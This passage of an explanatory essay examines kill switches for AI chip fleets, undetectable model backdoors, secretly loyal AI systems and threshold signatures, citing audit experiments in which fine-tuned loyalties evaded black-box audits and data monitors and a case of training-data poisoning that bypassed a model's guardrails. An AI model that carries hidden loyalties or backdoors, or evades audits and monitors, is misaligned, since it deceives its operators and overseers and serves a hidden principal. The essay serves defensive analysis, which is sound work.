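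Separate keys are worse in an emergency. The single key gives a 95% chance of stopping the whole fleet within ten minutes. With 50 keys, the chance that every guard signs in time is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and on average two or three sites are still running after ten minutes. That may be tolerable if the company is withdrawing a faulty product, but not if a dangerous model can copy itself from one site to another.

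The company could instead split the fleet's key into five shares and require any three of them for a signature. This works better by almost every measure if each share is as hard to steal as a whole key and each guard responds as quickly.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a successful theft | Chips one success exposes | Chance of stopping every site in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for the fleet | 1% | 200,000 | 95% |
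| One key per site | 39% | 4,000 | 8% |
| One fleet key in five shares, any three needed | 0.001% | 200,000 | 99.9% |

The figures for the split key depend heavily on the guards failing independently. If all five use the same type of hardware module, one flaw in it could expose every share. A convincing false alarm could also persuade three guards to sign without any theft. Keeping all 50 site keys in one vault would make emergency orders as fast as with a single key, but would remove the benefit of separate keys.

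If the same fleet used licences, a thief with a stolen key could keep chips running but could not stop them. In an emergency, the company could refuse to renew the licences, and the chips would stop as their remaining licences ran out. This would need no signature and would work even at a site that had cut its connections. With one-day licences and no stockpiling, the last chip would stop within 24 hours, but a fault that interrupted renewals for more than a day would also shut down the fleet. Seven-day licences would give the company up to a week to repair such a fault, but would also let a dangerous model run for up to a week.

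The company could add a signed stop command to one-day licences. Most sites would then stop within minutes, and a site that blocked the command would stop within a day. The company would have to guard the command key as well, because anyone who stole it could shut down the fleet immediately.

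## Backdoors hidden from users and auditors

Chip licences and shut-off commands still work when everyone knows about them, but a designer can also make a backdoor inside a model infeasible to find. This hides it from thieves, but also from engineers at a bank that uses the model, regulators and expert witnesses in court, because the proofs of undetectability cover every efficient test, regardless of who runs it or why.

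The owner of a hidden backdoor can prove to an inspector that it exists by showing the key or, in some designs, by giving a zero-knowledge proof of having one. But nobody can establish that a finished model has no such backdoor by examining it. A proof that training was honest would help, but only if the supplier prepared it during training and it also covered the random numbers used in training.

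### What secrecy adds to an unforgeable backdoor

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle, partly because many people have to know a cipher's design, and replacing it takes far longer than replacing a leaked key.

Even an outsider who reads the whole model cannot forge triggers for the signature backdoor. If disclosing a backdoor would let outsiders use it, it was never unforgeable and probably relies on something like a fixed password.

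Secrecy does help against an attacker at level 4. An administrator who wants to delete the verifier, or put his own key in it, first has to know that it exists and where it is. Hiding it slows him down, although some treatments disable a backdoor without finding it. But the owner gives up outside review. Independent researchers, not Juniper or the laboratory that certified its devices, discovered that the second generator never ran. Customers who don't know about the backdoor also can't watch for someone else using it.

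So when customers have agreed to the access, hiding it gives the owner only some protection against its removal. Hiding it benefits Snoogle much more, because the bank would refuse the model if it knew about the access.

An owner could announce the backdoor but obfuscate the model so that nobody can locate it. An inspector could not then confirm that the announced backdoor is the only one, or that it does only what the owner says. If the verifier is visible, the inspector can compare its key with the published one, disconnect the verifier, and test the rest of the model separately.

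### Loyalty to one person or group

The backdoors described so far make a model do something specific when it receives a trigger. A designer could instead give the model a goal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) compares a secretly loyal AI system to a spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Kwon and colleagues define secret loyalty more formally in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing about the loyalty. The principal might be a government, a company executive or another powerful person.

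According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. If a coding assistant inserts one particular flaw when it sees a password, its loyalty is narrow in both respects and is an ordinary backdoor. At the other extreme, an assistant might consider in every conversation whether it could help a certain minister, and decide for itself how to do so.

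An assistant of the second kind has no fixed trigger for trigger inversion to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that investigators can instead list the people and organisations that could plausibly be the principal and test for loyalty to each one. There are far fewer plausible principals than possible trigger strings, although each test is much harder than trying a password.

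If a secret loyalty doesn't depend on a password, outsiders have no password to steal, but the principal may still need to give the model orders. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the model must then recognise him, perhaps by a password, by facts that only he would know, or by his writing style. An outsider who learned how the model recognises the principal could impersonate him. Auditors could also try impersonating him to expose a hidden loyalty.

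### Why insiders are the main concern

Outsiders can already plant simple backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. A loyalty that works in many situations is harder to plant. The attacker probably needs more data, a way to check the result, and some assurance that later training won't erase it, all of which are easier for company insiders to get.

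Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A chief executive may be able to demand exemption from monitoring and a model without safety training. As AI systems take over research, he could order them to build a model with a secret loyalty to himself, with few human colleagues left to notice. That model could then pass its loyalty on to the successors it helps train. According to Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, such attacks could become catastrophic at roughly the time AI systems match human experts at AI research.

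These are arguments about what could happen. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models still lacked the awareness and intelligence to scheme for a principal, but might acquire them soon. The closest public case, which seems to have been an accident, came in July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this.

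To make backdoors harder to plant, Forethought recommends having different teams control different stages of development, having several people review all the code, and recording a fingerprint of the weights straight after training. The fingerprint reveals later tampering but not a loyalty instilled during training. Auditors would therefore need the training data, the training code and its change history, as well as the model. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It has more confidence in safeguards that the leader cannot remove without someone else's consent, such as terms in a government contract.

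### Experiments on narrow loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested whether auditors could find a model's secret loyalty by questioning it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users, under narrow conditions, to take extreme, harmful actions that favoured a particular politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

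The loyalty took far more training examples than a simple backdoor. With the same fine-tuning method, a 7-billion-parameter model always answered a fixed sentence with a fixed declaration of love for the politician after 896 examples. The loyalty needed about 60,000 examples to appear in 70% to 77% of suitable conversations. This supports the view that loyalties are harder to plant, but 60,000 examples would not be much of an obstacle for someone who runs a company's training.

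The researchers then audited the models without looking at their weights. In one method, they wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model continue it. In another, an automated auditor called Petri held whole conversations with the model, and a second AI system scored them. The researchers varied the auditor's prior knowledge across five levels, and at the highest the auditor knew more than any real auditor would.

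At the first four levels, Petri's scores for the loyal models were largely indistinguishable from those for ordinary models. At the highest level, Petri brought out the loyalty in 40% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model. When the researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter model with five politicians, the true principal stood out on three of the four scores. An auditor who already has the right suspicion may therefore be able to confirm it.

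The team also trained models on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples. An AI monitor rated samples of this data from 1 to 5 for how worrying they looked.

| Poisoned share of the training data | Loyal behaviour in suitable test conversations | Loyal behaviour in the best-informed audit | Samples rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0 of 100 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 100 | 3 of 5 |
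| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 100 | 1 of 3 |

The second and third columns differ so much because the loyalty rarely appeared in conversations unlike those in the training data. That made the loyalty harder to find, but it would also make it less useful to a principal. The researchers think an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable.

They conclude that monitoring the data works well, because even one flagged sample could start an investigation. The evidence for this is thin, since the last column rests on 15 samples in all and measures false alarms, not how many poisoned examples the monitor missed. The black-box results are also less precise than they look. For every method except Petri, the team collected 30 answers at each combination of model and level, and a method that worked one time in ten would find nothing in 30 attempts about 4% of the time.

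An attacker may also be able to disguise the training data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues instructed one model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country from the answers and trained other models on the rest. Those models still became pro-British. Neither rewording every sample nor using an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked prevented this. However, scheming on a country's behalf goes far beyond liking it, and nobody has shown that this method can teach a model to scheme.

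### What auditors gain by looking inside

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which four teams tried to discover a goal that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, and the data revealed the goal. The fourth team could only query the model and failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors the training data, but it doesn't show how much they would learn from the weights alone.

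Auditors can also use probes, which are simple programs that read a model's internal activity to detect, for example, whether it is lying. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* notes that probes have detected earlier backdoored models and suggests trying them on models with secret loyalties. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes matched or outperformed black-box monitors on many tasks. But they were ineffective in one test on models with hidden goals, and access to internal activity did not help an automated auditor in another study.

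These results are consistent with the proofs of undetectability, because the researchers planted the goals through ordinary training. An insider could combine a loyalty with one of the obfuscated designs to hide it behind a switch that no efficient probe would find.

### Is the threat manageable?

Kwon and colleagues call the threat tractable because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee gives five reasons secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise by accident.

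The first is that defenders may be able to copy the attacker's method and study the resulting models to learn what to look for. He calls this a weak claim, since the method need not leave a recognisable trace. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who knows the auditors' tests can also keep adjusting the model until it passes. Knowing the method does not help testers detect the undetectable designs, because the proofs hold even when the tester knows it.

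Banerjee also expects attackers to instruct automated researchers in plain language, so a company could catch them by monitoring staff requests. This should work against a junior engineer, but it is less convincing against an executive who can switch off the monitoring. Banerjee lists that power among his reasons for worrying about executives.

His third argument is that models from different companies are unlikely to have the same principal, so they can check one another's work. But he thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable model to check the leader's. He adds that catching an attacker once usually stops him from trying again, though this applies less to a foreign intelligence service, which is hard to prosecute or keep out of a network.

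The remaining reason is that the list of suspects is short. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training. The auditor must also guess what activates the loyalty. With 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination of principal and condition, checking 25 principals takes 50,000 conversations, and checking 2,000 takes 4 million. AI systems could hold that many conversations but might still miss the loyalty. The diluted model whose loyalty showed in 3 of 100 conversations would have a 54% chance of going undetected in 20 conversations about the right principal under the right condition.

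The argument that the problem is tractable is therefore strongest when the auditors are independent and have the data, and the attacker cannot rewrite the rules. These conditions are most likely to fail when the attackers are the company's own leaders.

### Access that the owner discloses

A developer with a legitimate reason for a backdoor can avoid much of this problem by disclosing what the access does, who can authorise its use, and the verification key. Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company states openly. The same applies to a disclosed maintenance command, because customers can object, negotiate limits or buy another model. Disclosure doesn't prove that there is no second, secret backdoor, so it can't replace an audit.

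The developer can also record every use in a log that it cannot edit without being detected. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone with an earlier copy of the log can detect the change. To stop the key-holder from skipping the log, the verifier can require two signatures on each trigger, one from the key-holder and one from an independent log operator who signs only after publishing the entry.

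The log also helps against outsiders. A thief who steals the owner's key at level 5 still needs the log operator's signature, and the owner can see an entry he did not make. The operator can publish only the hash of a sensitive command at first and the full text a month later. But an administrator at level 4 can remove the second check along with the first, and the operator can block an emergency command by refusing to sign or by being offline. The log reveals misuse only after it has happened.

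### Three signatures out of five

To prevent misuse instead of merely recording it, the owner can require any three of five holders to sign, as with the split key for the chip fleet. Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret like this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5. The owner chooses a random curve that has the value 5 at zero, such as

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

and gives the five holders its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 19, 32, 49 and 70. Any three points determine a curve of this kind. The first three holders can calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 32 = 5. Two holders cannot, because curves through their two points can have different values at zero. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing at all about the secret.

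To guard against insiders, the holders of a split key should generate it jointly, because one person who creates the key and then splits it can keep a copy. If three holders combine their shares on one computer, whoever controls it gets the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder uses their share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that the model can check as before.

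Suppose two holders work for the developer and the others work for a regulator, a customers' association and an independent auditor. One dishonest employee can do nothing with a single share, and even a chief executive who controls both employees needs a share from an outsider. The three outsiders can use the key without the developer. This is useful if the developer goes bankrupt, but it requires the developer to trust them.

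The table assumes that each holder has a 2% chance of being willing to misuse the key and a 5% chance each year of losing his share, all independently.

| Who must sign | Enough dishonest holders to misuse the key | Access lost within one year | Access lost within ten years if nobody replaces lost shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.00003% | 1% |
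| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% | 32% |
| All five | 0.0000003% | 23% | 92% |

Requiring three of five holders to cooperate makes misuse about 250 times less likely than with a single holder, and also makes losing access less likely. But lost shares accumulate unnoticed, so over ten years the risk of losing access rises to almost a third. If the holders test their shares every year and replace any that are missing, that risk falls to about 1.2%. The protection against misuse disappears if one employer can pressure three of the holders.

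In 2025, the IACR, the professional association of academic cryptographers, had to void its online election because a trustee lost his share of the decryption key. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that three trustees each held a share, and all three shares were necessary to count the votes. The trustee who lost his share, Moti Yung, had described asymmetric backdoors with Adam Young in 1996.

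heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently worried more about trustees colluding than about locking themselves out. For the new election, Graham Turner reported, the IACR would require only two of the three trustees and give them clearer written procedures. With the 5% chance of loss assumed above, that change would cut the risk of a lockout from about 14% a year to 0.7%. It would also let any two trustees decrypt the votes together, which the original rule was meant to prevent.
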